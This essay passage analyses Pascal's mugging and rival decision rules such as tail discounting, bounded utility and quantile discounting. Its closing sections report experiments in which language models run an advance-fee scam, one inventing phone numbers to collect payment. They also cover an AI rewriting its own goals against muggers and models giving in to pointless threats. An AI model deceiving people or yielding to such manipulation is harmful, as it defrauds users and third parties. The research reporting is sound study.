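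Tail discounting can still lead to fanaticism, as the lottery with two million prizes shows. With a cut-off of one in a million, a tail discounter trims the two largest prizes and the two smallest. The third-largest prize then makes up about 99% of the remaining expected value. She would give up almost anything for a one-in-two-million chance at that prize, although this probability is half her cut-off, merely because the lottery also includes two larger prizes.

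Kosonen notes that under tail discounting, Pascal should pay the mugger if he already has a large enough chance of an equally good outcome for some unrelated reason. The historical Pascal was a devout Christian. Suppose he gives an even chance to a heaven that is finite but lasts much longer than 1,000 quadrillion days. If there is no heaven and the mugger delivers, the reward is no longer among the best things that could happen to Pascal, because better outcomes have half of all the probability. A tail discounter therefore counts the reward in full, which makes the offer worth about 50 days, so Pascal should pay.

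He could avoid this by ignoring the largest *differences* that his choice might make. Heaven would then not affect the comparison, because he thinks it equally likely whether or not he pays. But comparing options by their differences can rank them in a circle. In another of Kosonen's examples, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and a discounter ignores any case with a probability below 2%.

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
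|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Ticket B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Ticket C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

She compares the tickets two at a time, and treats numbers as a single case if they give the same pair of payoffs.

- **A beats B.** Numbers 1 and 2 form one case with a probability of 2%, so it counts, and A is worth $20 against $10.
- **B beats C.** Number 1 is now a case on its own. She drops it, which leaves $10 against $1.
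- **C beats A.** Numbers 1 and 2 are now different cases of 1% each. She drops both, which leaves $1 against nothing.

She could avoid the circle by dividing the cases according to all three tickets at once. She would then drop numbers 1 and 2 and choose B. But if the shop ran out of C, the first two numbers would become a single case again and she would switch from B to A, although neither ticket had changed. According to Cibinel, letting the cut-off vary with the context doesn't help either, because one of the two failures always recurs.

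### Paying to keep a bad ticket

The most serious difficulty for tail discounting is a money pump that Kosonen adapts from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. In the following version, Ana values every dollar equally and trims 1% from each end. She has a ticket for a draw from a bag of 100 balls. It pays her $100 if the ball is white or grey and costs her $1 million if it is black. There are 98 white balls, one grey and one black. A dealer sets out two offers in advance:

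1. Before the draw, Ana can pay 50 cents to hear no more from him. She then keeps her ticket and takes whatever it brings.
2. If she doesn't pay, he draws a ball and tells her only whether it is white. If it isn't, he offers to tear up the ticket for nothing.

Ana starts with the second offer. If the ball isn't white, her ticket has an even chance of costing her $1 million, which is far too likely to ignore, so she would let him tear it up. Refusing the first offer therefore gives her a 98% chance of $100 and a 2% chance of nothing, which is worth $98.98 after trimming.

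If she pays the 50 cents, the black ball has only a 1% chance, so she trims it away. That leaves a certain $99.50, so she pays.

Ana could have kept the same ticket for free by turning down both offers. Instead, she has paid the dealer 50 cents and lost her chance of escaping the black ball. Without trimming, her ticket has an expected value of about −$9,900, while refusing the first offer and accepting the second is worth $98. Increasing the loss on the black ball to $1 billion would not change her decision. A smaller cut-off wouldn't protect her, because the dealer could use a bigger bag.

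The pump works because Ana violates *independence*, an axiom of expected utility theory. If someone prefers one gamble to another, the axiom requires her to prefer a 2% chance of the first to a 2% chance of the second, as long as the other 98% is the same. Ana would rather have nothing than an even chance of winning $100 or losing $1 million. Yet she prefers a 2% chance of that bet to a 2% chance of nothing, because the probability of the loss is then only 1%, which is her cut-off for ignoring it. Pruss (2023) finds it very odd that a tiny probability of a terrible deal could be a good deal. He thinks a more gradual cut-off might avoid the problem in some cases, but that any view that ignores some probabilities will face similar ones.

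Ana could resolve at the start to refuse both offers and stick to that, which would save her the 50 cents. But if the dealer then announced that the ball wasn't white, she would have to keep an even chance of losing $1 million when she could walk away for free. Kosonen says that no reasonable view recommends this. Ana could also choose whatever looks best at each moment without thinking ahead. She would then refuse to pay, accept the second offer if it came, and lose nothing. But a dealer who knew this about her could exploit her with a different series of trades, and it is hardly rational to ignore one's own future choices.

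Fanatics also face a money pump, but it requires coin games with no limit on the length or the prize, while Ana's requires only a bag of balls and two decisions.

### Where could the cut-off lie?

People routinely guard against risks of around one in a million. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still train pilots to land with a failed engine, and crews plan for a failure before every take-off. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to cause a mass extinction, though the chance of an impact is about one in a million to one in 10 million per century. In an election with more than 10 million voters, a single vote often has less than a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, yet few people think voting for the public good is a form of Pascal's mugging.

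*Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that wearing a seat belt is almost no sacrifice, so it doesn't show that people would make large sacrifices at such odds. That is true, but a discounter with a cut-off of one in a million has to say more. On her view, it isn't worth even a penny to avoid a one-in-10-million chance of losing everything. She can defend the pilots and the astronomers only by adding up the risk over many flights or centuries, and she then needs a principle for which risks to add together.

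Regulators also treat risks below certain levels as negligible, or *de minimis*. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in its guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, describes a one-in-a-million risk of death per year as broadly acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration uses one in a million over a *lifetime* for cancer risks from residues of animal drugs in food, which is about seventy times stricter. The US Environmental Protection Agency generally accepts a lifetime cancer risk between one in 10,000 and one in a million at the contaminated sites it cleans up.

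These levels support Monton less than they might seem to. Each applies to one kind of harm to one person, so the stakes are fixed, and a regulator who simply compared costs with benefits might choose similar figures. The levels also don't justify ignoring the harm altogether. If all of Britain's roughly 70 million people faced the risk that the Health and Safety Executive calls broadly acceptable, about 70 would die of it every year, and the Executive still expects employers to take reasonable precautions.

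Regulators set a much lower threshold when many lives depend on one machine. European and American guidance on large airliners is that a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators reach this figure by a method that avoids the problem of division. They start with a target of one such accident in 10 million flight hours from all system failures together, assume that there are about 100 ways for the systems to cause one, and allow each of them a hundredth of the total.

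A cut-off would have to lie between 10^-9 and 10^-16 to stop Bostrom's mugger while leaving these practices alone. Monton's cut-off is in that range, and he accepts that each person can choose the exact figure, within reason. Kosonen finds that acceptable for private choices but less so in ethics, where the question is which option is really better.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes rounding down chances from rounding down credences. A lottery ticket's chance of winning is known, while Pascal's credence that the mugger will keep his promise is little more than a guess. Someone who rounded down only such guesses could dismiss the mugger without also dismissing the asteroid survey. She would still have to decide how poor a guess must be before she may ignore it, and her rule would not let her dismiss a mugger whose chance of delivering was known from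 a well-tested machine.

Any cut-off means treating probabilities just above and just below it very differently. Monton suggests reducing the weight of probabilities gradually as they approach the cut-off, and *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recommends the same. This removes the sudden jump, but as Kosonen points out, a large enough prize can offset any reduction that stops short of zero. So if value has no ceiling, someone with Monton's cut-off would still give up a certain and splendid future for everyone on Earth in exchange for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a sufficiently better one.

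## Is there a consistent position between counting everything and dropping the improbable?

A ceiling on utility lets a person turn down the mugger without leaving any probability out. Suppose someone gives the saving of x lives a utility of

u(x) = x/(x + 1,000)

and maximises expected utility. Every extra life raises her utility, but the total never reaches 1. Saving 1,000 people for certain has a utility of 0.5. A one-in-1,000 chance of saving any number of people has an expected utility below 0.001, so no prize at those odds could tempt her to give up the 1,000.

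She still accepts some long shots. Under this function, a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a million people is exactly as good as saving one person for certain, and the same chance of saving more than a million is better. She values a St. Petersburg game that saves 2, 4, 8 or more lives about as highly as saving nine or ten people for certain. Unlike the fanatic, she doesn't consider the game better than every prize it offers, so the trick with the blue and green coins doesn't work on her.

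She runs into difficulty when outcomes approach the upper limit of her utility. Saving a million people for certain has a utility of 0.999001. A 99.9% chance of saving 10^100 people has an expected utility just below 0.999, so she takes the million rather than accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of failure for a vastly larger gain. Beckstead and Thomas consider this timidity implausible for many kinds of goods. Replacing the 1,000 in the formula with a larger number means the problem arises only when more lives are at stake, but it also weakens her defence against the mugger. If Pascal valued happy days by x/(x + 10^18), the mugger's original offer would be worth about 50 days to him, and he would hand over his wallet.

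Much also depends on whom the function counts. If it counts everyone who exists, not just the people her choice saves, a world of 10 billion people already has a utility of 0.9999999, so almost nothing she does there can matter much. In an example adapted from Barrett, she thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that she is the only person in existence, and that otherwise there are 10 billion people. She can arrange for 10^60 more happy people to exist if the world is large, or for one more if it is small. The first plan adds about one ten-millionth to her expected utility and the second about one millionth, so she should choose the second, even though that means giving up a 99.9% chance of 10^60 more happy people for a 0.1% chance of one more.

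### Small differences in probability

Most discussions of long shots compare a certain gain with a tiny chance of a huge one. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that this is a special case. In most real choices, the huge gain might happen anyway, and the long shot only makes it slightly more likely, as when someone votes in an election. He illustrates the difference with two tables, shown here with numbers filled in, where the payoffs are lives saved.

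| A small probability | 999,998 in a million | 2 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1,000,000 |

| A small difference | 499,999 in a million | 500,001 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 1,000,001 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1,000,000 |

In both tables, the long shot saves one more life on average and raises the chance of the large prize by two in a million. But the second table contains no small probabilities. The safe bet improves every outcome by one life, and the long shot moves the prize into a very slightly more probable column. Tarsney expects anyone who finds taking the long shot absurd in the first table to find it just as absurd in the second.

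Tail discounting, which trims a slice of probability from the best and worst outcomes, treats the two tables differently. If the slice is one in 1,000, trimming removes the whole chance of the large prize in the first table, so a tail discounter takes the safe bet. In the second table it removes only a little of each outcome. The long shot still comes out ahead by about one life, so a tail discounter is no more cautious in that case than someone who maximises expected value.

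The bounded function above favours the safe bet in both tables, but in other cases it gives great weight to small differences in probability. Suppose the future will almost certainly contain 10^20 happy lives, with one chance in a million that it will contain none. Someone can either remove that risk or add 1,000 happy lives whatever happens. Removing the risk adds about a millionth to her expected utility. Adding the lives adds only about half a millionth, because they raise utility from 0 to 0.5 if the future would otherwise be empty, but add almost nothing if it contains 10^20 lives, since utility is then already close to its ceiling. She should therefore remove the risk. She should do the same if the risk were one in a trillion trillion, because that reduces the value of both options by the same factor.

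### A rule that goes round in a circle

Someone who wants to avoid being swayed by small differences in probability, as well as by small probabilities, needs a stronger rule. It would have to specify an improvement, such as saving 1,000 lives, and a small probability. It would then always rank getting that improvement for certain above shifting that much probability from any worse outcome to any better one.

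Tarsney describes such a rule, which he calls *quantile discounting*. It lines up each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the options at every point along the line, worst with worst, median with median and so on. If one option is ahead over only a tiny share of the line, and the other is ahead over a large enough share of the rest, the rule selects the other. In the second table, the long shot is ahead over two millionths of the line, where it gives a million lives and the safe bet gives one. Everywhere else the safe bet is ahead by one life, so the rule selects it. Unlike tail discounting, which ignores thin slices only at the ends of the line, quantile discounting can ignore them anywhere.

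The rule leads to circular preferences. Suppose a spinner is equally likely to stop on red, green or blue, and a player ignores any advantage that covers no more than a third of the line. A third is far too high for a realistic cut-off, but it keeps the example short. Four tickets pay the following amounts in dollars.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ticket 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
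| Ticket 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Ticket 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

She starts with Ticket 1. Ticket 2 pays a dollar more on green and blue and less only on red, which covers just a third of the line, so she swaps. Ticket 3 pays more than Ticket 2 on red and blue, so she swaps again. Ticket 4 pays more than Ticket 3 on red and green, so she swaps a third time. Each swap adds a dollar to every colour and takes four dollars from a different one, so after three swaps her guaranteed $4 has become a guaranteed $3. She prefers Ticket 1 to Ticket 4, so a dealer who charged her a cent for each swap could move her back to Ticket 1 and repeat the cycle.

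A smaller cut-off only requires more colours and more tickets. Tarsney proves that every rule that always resists small enough differences leads to circular preferences if there is no best possible outcome and getting a better outcome for certain is preferable to getting a worse one for certain. Cibinel had found cycles in particular ways of dropping small probabilities, but Tarsney's proof covers any method.

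One could avoid the cycle with a utility function that reaches its upper bound. For example, every outcome at least as good as a trillion people living long, happy lives might have the same, maximum utility. Someone who held this view would see no reason to save another billion people in a world that was already that good, even if she could do so with certainty and without giving anything up. Tarsney doesn't find this view plausible, and worrying about tiny probabilities doesn't seem to be a reason to accept it.

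Accepting the cycle is a little easier to defend, because it can be extremely long. A person who ignores differences below 10^-15 may have no cycle shorter than 10^15 steps, and at one swap per second a dealer would need about 32 million years to take her through one. But she would still prefer each ticket to the one before it and the first to the last, even if no one had time to exploit her.

### Permission to go either way

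In later work, Tarsney defends *constrained permissivism*, the view that no single attitude to long shots is required. It allows a person to maximise the expectation of any bounded utility function that rises with value, or to have no settled preference between some safe bets and some long shots. It forbids full fanaticism, because of the coin games, and always resisting small differences, because of the cycles.

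A person can have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them. A student may have no preference between a career in medicine and one in music, and still have none when offered an extra dollar for choosing medicine. If she were exactly indifferent, the dollar would decide the matter. Her lack of preference seems to expose her to a money pump, because she could swap medicine with the extra dollar for music, and then music for medicine without the dollar, leaving her a dollar worse off.

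Tarsney answers that a rational person considers her choices together. He treats preferences as intentions about future choices and requires her to rule out any plan that leaves her with something clearly worse than she could have had. If she gives up the medicine and the extra dollar, she must intend not to accept the medicine alone later. She might change her mind, but so might someone with complete preferences.

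In the spinner example, suppose the player starts with only one preference, for Ticket 1 over Ticket 4, and treats each choice she makes as settling another preference. She swaps Ticket 1 for Ticket 2, then Ticket 2 for Ticket 3. This commits her to ranking Ticket 3 at least as high as Ticket 1, and therefore above Ticket 4, so she refuses to swap Ticket 3 for Ticket 4.

She stops in time to avoid a certain loss, but not always a nearly certain one. With a million colours, she would start with a guaranteed $1,000,001. If she refused only the final swap, her ticket would pay $2 million on one colour and $999,999 on every other. She would have given up $2 for a one-in-a-million chance of gaining about $1 million. Tarsney concedes that resisting small differences for as long as consistency allows might be unreasonable, but he doesn't think it is obviously irrational.

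His view is less restrictive for people who lean towards fanaticism. These people can choose by expected value in any finite set of options, however extreme, and need to depart from it only in cases like the coin game with infinite expected value. There they must be willing to keep some large enough prize instead of exchanging it for another game. People who lean the other way run into trouble sooner, in the case with just four tickets and a spinner.

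Under permissivism, Pascal in Bostrom's story may either keep his wallet or hand it over. This supports the common feeling that refusing the mugger is not a mistake in reasoning. But it will disappoint anyone who also thinks that paying *is* a mistake, and it doesn't help Pascal decide what to do.

### Rejecting fanaticism outright

Barrett thinks people can reject fanaticism altogether. He calls his position moderation and argues that its difficulties are either avoidable or no worse than the fanatic's.

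He begins with the devil's tickets, where each trade offers a dying woman a slightly lower chance of a much longer life. If some probabilities are small enough to neglect, it seems there must be a precise trade at which she should stop, and any choice of that point looks arbitrary. Barrett replies that the boundary is vague, like the boundary of a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a few grains are clearly not one. In the same way, no single trade seems to make her chance negligible, although one in 10^21 clearly is. Vagueness explains why every trade looks attractive and the whole series looks foolish. But it doesn't tell her where to stop, and she has to stop somewhere, so her position is much like the one permissivism would leave her in.

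Barrett leans towards a rule that discounts tiny probabilities of making an enormous *difference*. This rule would let Pascal ignore the mugger even if he hoped for a long afterlife in heaven. It would also let a donor ignore research with a 10^-18 chance of creating 10^27 happy lives, even if those lives had a 1% chance of existing anyway.

Because the rule ignores small differences in probability, it can lead to cyclic choices, as Barrett's own example shows. With a cut-off of 5%, a player holds a ticket for a certain $1 million. She swaps it for one that gives $50 for certain plus a 95% chance of $1 million, because she ignores the drop of 5 percentage points in her chance of the million. She then swaps that for a ticket that gives $100 for certain plus a 90% chance of $1 million. But her chance of $1 million is now 10 points lower than with the original ticket, which is too large a difference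 to ignore, so she pays to get the original back.

Barrett argues that fanatics fare at least as badly, because they would pay any finite sum to exchange a coin-game prize for another game. But the comparison is closer than it looks, since the player in his example would pay up to $99,900 for her original ticket, and more if the prize were larger. Her problem also arises with just three tickets, while the fanatic's requires a game with infinitely many possible outcomes.

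Another drawback, which Barrett admits, is that the rule sometimes selects an option that another stochastically dominates. In the earlier example with the distant galaxy, he would compare the safe bet and the long shot without counting the galaxy, since the choice doesn't affect it. He then doesn't need to study distant galaxies or ancient Egypt, but he can end up with a lower chance of reaching each total that matters.

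### Giving outcomes different weights

Another approach keeps both probabilities and utilities but changes how people combine them. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets a cautious person give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Bottomley and Williamson criticise it in *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) for violating *betweenness*, the principle that someone who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent between taking either one and tossing a coin to choose.

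Tail discounting violates betweenness too. If a discounter trims 1% of the probability from each end, she values a 1.5% chance of $1 million the same as about $5,100 for certain. But if a coin toss decides which of the two she gets, her chance of the million falls to 0.75%, and she trims it away. The coin toss is then worth only about $2,600 to her, even though she values its two outcomes equally.

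Bottomley and Williamson also want a person's attitude to risk to be able to vary with the stakes, which they argue neither ordinary expected utility theory nor Buchak's allows. They favour weighted-linear utility theory, in which each outcome has a weight, w, as well as a utility, u. If p is an outcome's probability, the value of an option is

Σ(p × w × u) ÷ Σ(p × w)

Someone could count every life equally and still resist the mugger by giving enormous prizes very little weight. For example, if saving x lives has a utility of x and a weight of 1,000/(x + 1,000), then a one-in-1,000 chance of saving any number of people is worth at most about as much as saving one life for certain.

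With these weights, the formula ranks all options exactly as the bounded function x/(x + 1,000) does, so it doesn't avoid the ceiling. The person would still prefer saving a million people for certain to a 99.9% chance of saving 10^100. Other weights give different rankings, but the theory still assigns a single number to every option, so its rankings can't be circular. If more lives are always better, Tarsney's proof then implies that small differences in probability must sometimes outweigh a sure improvement.

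### When the rest of the world is uncertain

Permissivism may be less permissive than it seems. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney had already found that the modest requirement to reject any option that another stochastically dominates restricts people's choices far more than it appears to. It does so because of background uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how good the world is in respects that one's choice doesn't affect.

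Suppose a rescue attempt has an even chance of saving two people and an even chance of killing one. Considered alone, it neither dominates doing nothing nor is dominated by it, because it could save two lives but could also cost one. Now suppose the rescuer cares about the total value of the world and is unsure how much the rest of the world contributes. For any given total, the attempt brings the world up to that total if it succeeds and the rest of the world falls short by no more than two lives. It takes the world below that total if it fails and the rest of the world exceeds the total by less than one life.

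Success and failure are equally likely, and the first range is twice as wide as the second. So unless the rescuer thinks some totals are much more probable than nearby ones, the attempt raises the probability that the world reaches any given total, and it dominates doing nothing. This holds if the probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over a span of three lives. A wide distribution can meet this condition if its tails fall off exponentially or more slowly, but a bell curve can't, because its tails fall off by ever larger factors.

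Tarsney shows that even modest uncertainty makes the requirement strict. Suppose the rescuer is 95% confident that the value of the rest of the world lies within 500 lives of her middle estimate, and her distribution has exponential tails. The attempt still has a 50% chance of killing one person, but now has only a probability p of saving two. Expected value favours the attempt if p is above 25%, and dominance requires it if p is above about 25.2%. She therefore has almost no room for caution, even if she rejects maximising expected value. The same goes for anyone with a bounded utility function that covers the whole world and always rises with value, since such a function never favours a dominated option.

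The requirement no longer applies when the probability is small enough. Suppose the same rescuer must choose between saving one person for certain and a long shot at saving a vast number. Saving one person raises the chance that the world reaches her middle estimate by about 0.3 percentage points, which is the chance that the rest of the world falls short by one life or less. The long shot raises that chance by only half its probability, because half the time the rest of the world would have reached the total anyway. If its probability is below about 0.6%, it can't dominate. A larger prize doesn't help, because once the prize is big enough to make up any likely shortfall, adding more lives doesn't further raise the chance of reaching that total.

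This gives a principled reason to treat extreme long shots differently from ordinary risks without setting a fixed cut-off. The limit depends on how much the safe bet achieves and on how uncertain the person is about everything else. If the rescuer's uncertainty were a billion times wider, the limit would fall from 0.6% to about six in a trillion.

Whether Pascal's probability is below the limit therefore depends on what he cares about. He values his wallet at one happy day and gives the mugger a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise. If he cares only about his own life, and is unsure by some tens of thousands of days how much happiness it will otherwise contain, the limit is around one in tens of thousands. Dominance then leaves him free to keep his wallet, whatever the mugger promises. But suppose he cares equally about all the happiness in the world, past and future. If his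 uncertainty about that total has fat enough tails and exceeds about half a trillion human lifetimes, the limit for a single day falls below one in 10 quadrillion, and a large enough promise would make paying the dominant choice. He could then refuse only muggers he trusted even less.

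## Can a dishonest speaker exploit the way a person treats unlikely claims?

How much Pascal should trust a mugger depends partly on the mugger's motive. Unlike a pen that detects forged banknotes, a mugger has a stake in the result. He wants the wallet and will say whatever he thinks will get it. If he knows how Pascal treats unlikely claims, he can shape his claim to fit. When Yudkowsky asked himself in 2007 why he wouldn't pay, one possibility he considered was that he had an instinct against being exploited by arguments "anyone could make".

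### What a reputation for paying attracts

A fraud gains by approaching Pascal if the chance of payment times the value of the wallet is greater than the value of his time. If the speech takes one livre's worth of effort and the wallet holds 10 livres, he should try it on anyone who pays more than one time in ten. Pascal's reputation therefore affects how many frauds he meets. Suppose one fraud a year approaches him if people know he refuses, and 1,000 if they know he pays. A real Operator hardly needs the money, so suppose Pascal's chance of meeting one who will keep his word is one in 10 quadrillion each year, whatever his reputation.

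| | Known to refuse | Known to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds each year | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a given speaker will deliver | 1 in 10^16 | 1 in 10^19 |
| Value of a promise of 10^18 days | 100 days | 0.1 days |
| Value of a promise of 10^21 days | 100,000 days | 100 days |

Someone who pays hears the speech from a thousand times as many liars as someone who refuses, so hearing it is weaker evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. If every speaker promises 10^18 happy days and Pascal pays them all, he gives up 1,000 happy days a year for an expected gain of 100.

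This argument is about reputation, so it doesn't cover a payment that nobody else hears about. In Bostrom's story, Pascal is alone with the mugger in a dark alley. If he can pay once in secret, he encourages only the mugger, who may try again.

The argument also fails against larger promises. If every speaker promises 10^21 days, paying them all means giving up 1,000 days a year for a chance worth 100,000. More liars would lower the value of each promise again, but the number of liars is limited, so a speaker can always make up for them with a larger promise. If all eight billion people on Earth tried the speech on Pascal every day, the chance that any given speaker would deliver would be about 3 in 10^29, and a promise of 10^29 days would still be worth about three wallets.

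One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that a number too large to check is irrelevant, because even a being who could carry out such a threat would do better to exaggerate. Another replied that anyone who could kill 3^^^3 people would have no need to exaggerate. If the number is irrelevant, the mugger benefits, because Pascal then has no reason to lower the probability he assigns to the mugger's claim as the number grows.

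### What a policy of refusing costs

A person who always refuses loses only the genuine offers. This loss is small if honest speakers can do something that would be unprofitable for a fraud. For example, an honest seller can accept payment on delivery, and a real Operator could grant the happy days before collecting the wallet.

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested a common scam in which a seller offers free furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance. Ten language models each played both roles, in a total of 1,200 conversations, and the buyer paid in advance in 61% of them. When the seller went along with the scam, three fairly trusting types of buyer paid 87% to 92% of the time. A guarded buyer, who wanted signs that the seller could be found, paid only 21% of the time.

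The guarded buyer's test was easy to pass by lying. The model Kimi K3 invented a phone number in 16 of these conversations and got the money in all 16. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to payment on delivery in all 30 of its conversations with the guarded buyer, so the buyer risked nothing. The buyers were following instructions about what would persuade them, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real people would pay. But they show why it matters whether a liar can pass a test without giving anything up.

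The experiment also suggests that fraud will become more common. The 1,200 conversations cost at most $18 in total, counting both sides, or about 1.5 cents each. At that rate, a swindler could talk to 2,000 people for about $30 and make a profit by collecting $35 from one of them, leaving aside the cost of accounts and listings.

Refusing everyone does more harm when honest people have to sound like frauds. A traveller whose wallet really has been stolen asks strangers for the train fare in the same words as a con man, and he can't repay them until he gets home. Someone who refuses everybody leaves him at the station, but she may reasonably accept that because a train fare is a limited loss. Pascal can't say the same of a genuine Operator who insists on payment in advance. By Pascal's arithmetic, even a minute chance of turning one away can outweigh the loss of any number of wallets.

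### Threats and offers

Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill people, whereas Bostrom's mugger offers a reward. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that the threat is easy to deal with by committing in advance to ignore all blackmail and accept only trades that benefit both sides. Carrying out a threat usually gains the blackmailer nothing, so he has no reason to threaten someone he knows will refuse.

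A commitment to refuse threats doesn't protect Pascal from Bostrom's mugger, who offers a trade that would benefit both sides. Pascal could commit to refusing offers too, and fewer people would then make them, but by his own figures he would be discouraging trades worth making.

Even against threats, the commitment works only under certain conditions. Let t be the chance that someone with real powers threatens a person, and k the chance that he then kills his victims. Both depend on whether she has committed herself to refusing or is willing to pay. Leaving aside the five dollars, the commitment saves lives on average if

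t(refuse) × k(refuse) < t(pay) × k(pay)

The number of victims would multiply the expected deaths equally with or without the commitment, so the mugger can't change the answer by naming a larger number. But the commitment has to deter enough threats. Suppose a mugger with real powers always kills if she refuses and kills one time in 100 if she pays. Compared with paying, a commitment that makes such threats a thousand times rarer cuts the expected deaths to a tenth, while one that makes them only ten times rarer multiplies the expected deaths by ten. Nobody knows how beings from outside the Matrix choose whom to threaten. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that such a being might make threats just to test people, in which case a commitment might deter nothing.

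The mugger must also know about the commitment beforehand, and the person must be able to recognise a threat. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, point out that blackmail is hard to define. If two people must agree how to split $100 or get nothing, one who won't settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer. But one who asks for $50 is being reasonable, and so is a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays $3.95.

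A mugger can exploit this by rewording his threat. He might say that a rival is about to kill 3^^^^3 people and that he will rescue them for five dollars. If he is telling the truth, this is an offer, and the commitment doesn't apply. If he arranged the danger himself, it is blackmail, but the listener can't tell which it is.

### Arguments that one cannot check

Bostrom's Pascal pays because he can't find a flaw in the mugger's mathematics. Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, explains why this may be a poor reason to accept an argument. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped being persuaded by each side in turn only after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive but contradicted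 one another. One traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis and another to a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

Alexander defends this as correct Bayesian reasoning. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of one, and he should keep his prior. He limits the policy to notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about, but he thinks most people should apply it much more widely, because a clever politician or swindler could otherwise talk them into anything.

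Few people are that bad at telling true arguments from false ones. If true arguments persuade someone twice as often as false ones, being persuaded by an argument should still double her odds that it is true. Alexander also says that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. This goes further than his own reasoning allows, because worthless evidence leaves a probability unchanged and doesn't reduce it to zero.

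Distrusting clever speeches stops Pascal from raising his probability above his prior of one in 10 quadrillion, but by the mugger's arithmetic that prior is already high enough. To keep his wallet, Pascal must distrust the step from the arithmetic to the conclusion that he should pay. Alexander seems to distrust that step, since he lists Pascal's mugging among the arguments that he has never heard anyone coherently refute and has never seen anyone fully live by.

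There is some historical support for this kind of stubbornness. A law student who commented on the reposted essay had researched American eugenics and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, only Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student considered Butler wrong about everything else and wondered whether he had simply been lucky. A judge who ignores good arguments will sometimes be right when everyone else is wrong, but Butler's record on other questions is a reason not to copy him.

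The same habit also shuts out true warnings. Alexander admits that people who never acquire it are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but says that they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. If the physicists at Berkeley had treated Teller's question about the atmosphere as one more clever argument, nobody would have done the calculation. In Squire's experiment, one buyer dismissed a genuine warning about the swindle as a prompt injection, which is text planted to override a model's instructions.

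Doctors have a less drastic approach, which Alexander approves of. They ignore most exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, but change their practice once repeated trials and reviews support a finding. People who can't check an argument can thus rely on others who can. But this takes time, and the delay may do serious harm if the warning is urgent.

The word "mugging" is just as easy to abuse. Someone who wants to avoid an expensive precaution can call any warning a Pascal's mugging, true or false, so the label alone is no evidence against the warning. The critic has to show that the case resembles the original, for example that the probability is tiny, or that the speaker profits from being believed and offers nothing people can check.

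### Can someone mug a machine?

Yudkowsky originally worried about an AI that had no such defences and simply followed the calculation. The mugger wouldn't need to be a criminal, since a philosopher might try the argument on the AI as a joke. Yudkowsky stressed that an AI "*is* its code" and doesn't receive that code as a servant receives orders, which a sensible servant would question if they were absurd.

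Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might protect itself from such threats by changing its own goals. They imagine an AI that values only paperclips. A stranger claims to control the universe and threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. The AI could comply even if it thought the threat had only a 10^-12 probability of being real. It might therefore rewrite its goals so that giving in is no longer the best choice, and let potential muggers see the change.

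But the AI would judge this change by its existing goals, so it would make the change only if it expected more paperclips as a result. A person deciding whether to commit herself faces the same comparison. The AI would also have no reason to make itself immune to *offers*, because if Bostrom's mugger promised it enough paperclips, immunity would be a terrible loss by the standard of its existing goals.

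Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested another way of changing an agent's goals. The agent learns to care as much about a harmless act, such as the threatener burning $100 of his own money, as about the threatener spending $100 to hurt the agent's owner. The threatener can then threaten to burn the money with the same chance of success, and if the agent refuses, nobody else suffers. In 101 scenarios, extra training and a procedure that translated each harmless threat into an ordinary one both worked much better than simple instructions. This method wouldn't protect Pascal's wallet, but it could protect the 3^^^^3 people if the mugger switched to the harmless threat.

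Before the main experiment, the researchers noticed that some models seemed never to give in to threats, while others often gave in even to pointless ones. They had to adjust the instructions to correct for both. A model that gives in to a pointless threat is easier to exploit than Yudkowsky's machine, because the mugger doesn't need to name a large number.

No controlled experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested language models on Pascal's mugging itself. The closest is probably *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. With some randomness allowed in their answers, 26 named a finite sum, and the median was $10. When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, 26 models bid its expected value of $21. Most models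 therefore offered more for the limited game, although it can't be worth more than the original. They seem to give a sensible-sounding figure when the expected value is infinite and to calculate when it is finite. This is a concern because the mugger's offer is finite, so models might calculate its expected value and agree to pay.

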